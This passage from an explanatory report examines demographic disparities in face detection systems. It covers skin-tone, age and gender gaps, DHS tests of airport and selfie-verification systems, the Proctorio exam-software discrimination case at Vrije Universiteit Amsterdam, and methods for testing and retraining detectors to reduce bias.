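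### Skin tone

F2LA gave no clear answer on skin tone, but most other studies found that detectors did worse on people with darker skin. (Moussi and colleagues cite Mittal and colleagues among the studies showing this, although the text of that paper gives only disparities and no direction.)

Lighting is the obvious confounding factor, and Dooley and colleagues' work on Casual Conversations shows how to check for it. Their counts imply that 36% of the frames of darker-skinned people were dim, compared with 21% for lighter-skinned people. Dim light made five of the six detectors less robust, so lighting alone could have caused some of the difference by skin type. But the difference was also present in brightly lit frames and disappeared in dim ones, so unequal lighting can't be the whole explanation.

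Ferreira and colleagues used photographs taken at bus turnstiles, which limit confounding in another way because distance and background vary much less than in pictures from the web. The detectors still made more errors on Black passengers.

Yang and colleagues found that RetinaFace's detection rate across skin tones followed the size of each group in WIDER FACE, with lower rates for darker and rarer skin tones. This fits the idea that a lack of training examples causes the gap but doesn't test it, because darker-skinned people in WIDER FACE may also appear in harder pictures. The skin-tone disparity was small, at 0.96 points for the larger of two versions of the detector and 1.31 for the smaller, less accurate one.

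Moussi and colleagues' experiments are more informative because each one removed a single ethnic group from the training images. Recall for Black faces was 0.857 without Asian faces in training and 0.865 without Indian faces, while every other group scored between 0.894 and 0.920. When Black faces were left out, their recall fell to 0.835. Training on Black faces therefore raised their recall by two or three points, but it still trailed the other groups by about three to six points on test images matched for difficulty.

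Group size also doesn't predict how the other groups rank by recall. White people make up about 71% of the dataset, yet the detector found Asian and Indian faces slightly more often than White faces, and removing Asian faces from training didn't lower their recall. All these recalls are well above those for men and women in the same paper, so the two experiments can't have used the same model and test faces, and their figures shouldn't be compared.

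Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity over skin tone partly because lighting makes skin tone hard to judge. For example, Barack Obama's skin looks markedly different in two of the dataset's pictures. But ethnicity and skin tone are not interchangeable, as Sony AI's researchers showed by combining pronoun, skin type and ancestry. MTCNN did best on women of African ancestry with skin type II and worst on men of European ancestry with type IV. RetinaFace did best on women of Asian ancestry with type I and worst on men of African ancestry with type II. The best group was women and the worst was men for both detectors, but African ancestry appears in MTCNN's best group and RetinaFace's worst.

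The same researchers studied a related task, finding whole people in a picture. One detector's accuracy differed by skin tone, but it also depended on how many points of the body were visible. Among pictures with many visible points, the skin-tone gap was no longer significant. No comparable analysis exists for the skin-tone gaps in face detection on FHIBE, so it is unclear whether the same would happen there.

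### Age

The results for older people are the most consistent. Dooley and colleagues found that detection was less robust to noise for the oldest group than for middle-aged people in all 24 combinations of detector and dataset. Menezes and colleagues found that all five detectors had a high risk of missing the faces of people aged 46 to 85. These results agree with the lower recall for older people on FHIBE and with Mittal and colleagues' description of MTCNN's misses.

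A gap in detection rates between age groups may come from how people are photographed rather than from their age. In Yang and colleagues' study, detection rates by age mostly followed the number of training examples, but people aged 18 and under had the highest rate despite being a small group. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the way people photograph children, often in clear portraits with the child in the centre. If they are right, the advantage would vanish for a child at the edge of a crowd.

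Baldness may link the age gap to the gender gap, since men lose more hair than women as they age. FHIBE records age, pronouns and hair, so researchers could test this by comparing bald men with other men of the same age.

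## Judging a deployed system in the light of the findings

Mittal and colleagues tested four detectors that anyone can download, but no finished product. BlazeFace, the phone detector, is only one component of an app, which can also ask the user to move closer, turn on a lamp or try again. How often the app fails depends on those features as well as on the detector, so the gaps on F2LA can't be used as failure rates for a phone app, an airport gate or an exam program.

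### Commercial services and finished products

In 2022, Dooley and colleagues compared the commercial face detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google with three academic models, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. As a group, the commercial services were more robust to noise on all four datasets, but Dooley and colleagues found no systematic difference in the size of the disparities. They compared disparities by gender and age in each dataset, and by skin type and lighting in one. Of these ten comparisons, a commercial service had the largest disparity in four, an academic model had the largest in four, and two were ties.

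They also argued that if the companies had spent heavily on reducing bias, the spending had not worked. That goes beyond their evidence, because they scored only robustness to noise. A company could have missed fewer faces in clean pictures without improving its score. The result is also several years old. Of the three companies, only Microsoft stated when it had released its model (February 2021), so it is hard for outsiders to know whether the findings apply to the versions now on sale.

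The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested whole systems with volunteers. At airport checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses CAT-2 machines, which photograph travellers and compare the picture with the one on their ID. More than 1,600 volunteers took part in the tests in 2023 and 2024. Face capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

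A small difference could still exist. MeriTalk reported that CAT-2 matched 98% of Black volunteers and more than 99% of White volunteers. If the true rates were 98% and 99%, a test would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DHS acknowledged that its tests of border systems were similarly limited and could reliably detect only gaps of five percentage points or more.

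A prototype for TSA PreCheck, a programme for pre-approved travellers, did worse because of its detection step. Before matching, an algorithm checked whether the photograph contained a face. It was right between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. MeriTalk reported that it succeeded less often for people with darker skin. The matching worked well, so a test of that step alone would have missed the problem. The TSA responded by letting staff take the photograph manually, which added two or three seconds.

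This is stronger evidence about deployed systems than any F2LA score, because the volunteers used the equipment itself and nobody had to draw boxes around faces. It also shows how much products differ, since the same agency had one system with a clear detection gap and another in which the tests found none.

In a later test, DHS asked 16 vendors to match selfies with the portraits on identity documents. The test used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. None of the systems had trouble with the selfies, but some struggled to crop and extract the portrait from the document. For a couple of vendors, those failures varied by demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Document portraits are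 small and may be partly hidden by glare, so they are probably harder to detect. A bank that checked only the selfie step could overlook these demographic differences.

### How a detector's errors affect later steps

Besides missing faces, a detector can make a later attribute classifier less accurate by placing its boxes badly, as Yang and colleagues found with celebrity photographs. They tested 35 attributes, with the faces divided by gender, and the losses were statistically significant. Some of the loss may occur because a classifier trained on neatly aligned faces will do worse on faces cropped in any other way. Training it on the detector's boxes might recover part of the accuracy.

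They could not measure the effect of missed faces in the same way, because face datasets rarely include those faces. If a company builds its test set by running its own detector and keeping the faces it finds, that detector will score close to 100% for every group, however many faces it missed.

A gap at one step also doesn't predict the gap at the next. Sony AI's researchers tested three face verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. The models did worse on people who use "she", the reverse of the gap in detection. The researchers traced the verification gap to hairstyles, which varied more among the women. They suggested that developers make verification less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women. That change would not help a detector find the bald men's faces it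 misses.

Opposite gaps in detection and verification can cancel out. Suppose a system detects 98% of women's faces and 94% of men's, then correctly verifies 94% of the detected women and 98% of the detected men. Its overall success rate is 92.1% for both. A test of the whole system would find no gender gap, although most of the men's failures come from detection and most of the women's from verification. A company therefore needs to test each step separately as well as the whole system.

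### The harm depends on the use

A missed face at a login screen locks someone out. In street photographs that software is supposed to anonymise, it leaves a passer-by recognisable. In a search of camera footage, it may keep searchers from finding a missing child, but it would also help a fugitive avoid being found.

How much a given gap matters also depends on the use. For example, a detector used to blur faces in video might find 95% of faces in one group and 90% in another. If each passer-by appeared in ten frames and misses in different frames were independent, the chance of leaving a face unblurred in at least one frame would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, for the first group and 1 − 0.90¹⁰, or 65%, for the second. The five-point gap per frame would become a 25-point gap per person. In a search, detecting the face once is enough, and the chance of missing it in all ten frames would be negligible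 for both groups. Real frames resemble one another, so misses tend to occur together and the difference between the two uses would be less extreme.

Retries at a login screen, like extra frames, help if the first failure came from a blink or a turned head, but much less if it came from a dim room or the person's own appearance. The effect of repeated failure also depends on whether someone can help. The PreCheck travellers lost only a few seconds because staff could take over, but a student taking a timed exam at home may have nobody to ask.

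### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam during the pandemic, when the university monitored online exams with a program called Proctorio. The software sometimes failed to find her face and removed her from the exam, showing messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). Pocornie, who is Black, suspected that her skin colour was the reason. The university rejected her complaint and blamed an unstable internet connection. Proctorio said that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with its software.

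She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute decided that she had presented enough facts to justify a suspicion of discrimination. This shifted the burden of proof to the university, which had ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*.

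In its final ruling, in October 2023, the Institute found that the university had not discriminated by using Proctorio, because it had shown that the login problems had other causes, including a poor connection and Pocornie's glasses. The Institute also accepted that the university, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on Proctorio's own information instead of testing the software first. But the university had taken seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, which the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. The university apologised, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*.

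The interim ruling relied partly on research showing that facial recognition software generally does worse on darker skin. But "face not found" means the software failed to detect a face, and a recognition study is weak evidence about detection. Even a good detection study gives only average rates for a group, which can't establish why one student's exam failed.

A direct experiment would have been more useful. Pocornie could have logged in repeatedly on the same laptop, with and without her glasses, in bright and dim light, and on a good and a bad connection. Students with lighter skin could have done the same in the same room. Her suspicion would have gained strong support if she alone had failed in dim light, and the university's explanation would have gained strong support if everyone wearing glasses had failed. The final ruling settled the university's responsibility towards one student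 but provides no error rates for Proctorio by skin tone.

### How to check a detector before relying on it

The test pictures should come from the setting where the system will be used, with the same cameras, distances and lighting. Public test sets can mislead even about which group a detector handles worse. When Sony AI's researchers tested programs that find whole people in a picture, accuracy was higher for darker skin on their own FHIBE images but higher for lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. Most people in FHIBE also stand near the camera and in the middle of the picture, so a detector may score higher on it than it would in a crowded station. The tester must also keep every picture that contains a face, including those in which the detector found nothing.

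The number of people needed for a test depends on the smallest gap that would matter. About 130 in each group would usually reveal a gap as large as 88% versus 97%, but a gap of a point or two takes thousands, far more than F2LA's test set has. Many pictures of one person are no substitute for pictures of many people, because the same glasses or beard may cause every failure.

If the check uses bounding boxes, all annotators should follow one written rule about hair, ears and beards, ideally the rule behind the detector's training data. Mittal and colleagues advised researchers to look for loosely and tightly drawn boxes, which had distorted some of their own scores. Reporting results at several IoU thresholds helps separate faces the detector missed from faces it found but framed differently. A gap between groups that appears only at strict thresholds may not matter for a login, but it could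 matter for blurring, where the tester should also measure how much of each face the predicted box covers. For a finished product, it may be simpler to count how many people get through on the first attempt, after retries, and only with help from staff.

Comparing groups with matched pose and lighting helps explain a gap, but it shouldn't replace the unmatched comparison. If an exam program fails more often for students with poor lighting at home, those students still lose their exams.

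The results should give the number of faces found and missed in each group, with an uncertainty interval for every gap between groups. A single fairness score can hide too much. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research on recognition systems in which no single fairness metric proved reliable. With the counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### How much retraining can help

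If the check finds a gap, the developer can try to train it away. Yang and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on RetinaFace. The simplest gives more weight to faces from rare combinations of gender, age and skin tone. If P is a combination's share of the training faces, each face in it gets the weight

w = P of the rarest combination / P of the face's own combination

A face from a combination that makes up 20% of the data would count one-twentieth as much as a face from a combination that makes up 1%.

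Two other methods, gradient reversal and a confusion loss, push the network to discard demographic information. Yang and colleagues saw a drawback in this, because some of that information helps to find faces; glasses, for example, are associated with age but also help the detector. They therefore proposed an orthogonal method, which trains a demographic classifier alongside the detector and penalises the two for relying on the same features. They also proposed an attention method, which lets the detector emphasise different features depending on the demographics it predicts for a face.

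The table gives their results for the smaller version of RetinaFace, built on the MobileNet network. Bias here is disparity averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training method | Detection rate | Overall bias | Gender | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.19% | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Reweighting | 65.28% | 1.41 | 1.54 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Gradient reversal | 65.46% | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
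| Confusion loss | 65.20% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.01 |
| Orthogonal | 65.29% | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Attention | 64.95% | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 1.07 |

The orthogonal method did best overall, cutting bias from 1.47 to 1.32, or about 10%, without lowering the detection rate. The gap between men and women shrank from about 3.1 points to 2.7. The gain is real but modest, and it may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues tried several settings and selected among them. Most of MTCNN's gender gap had also remained after fine-tuning on F2LA.

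Switching to a larger network helped more. Without any of these changes, RetinaFace built on ResNet-50 had an overall bias of 1.19, lower than any method achieved with MobileNet, and it found 70.89% of faces. However, it may be too slow to run on a phone, and its age bias of 1.51 was hardly better. After any change, a developer needs to check every group again. Reweighting, for example, gave the lowest skin-tone bias in the table but raised the age bias.
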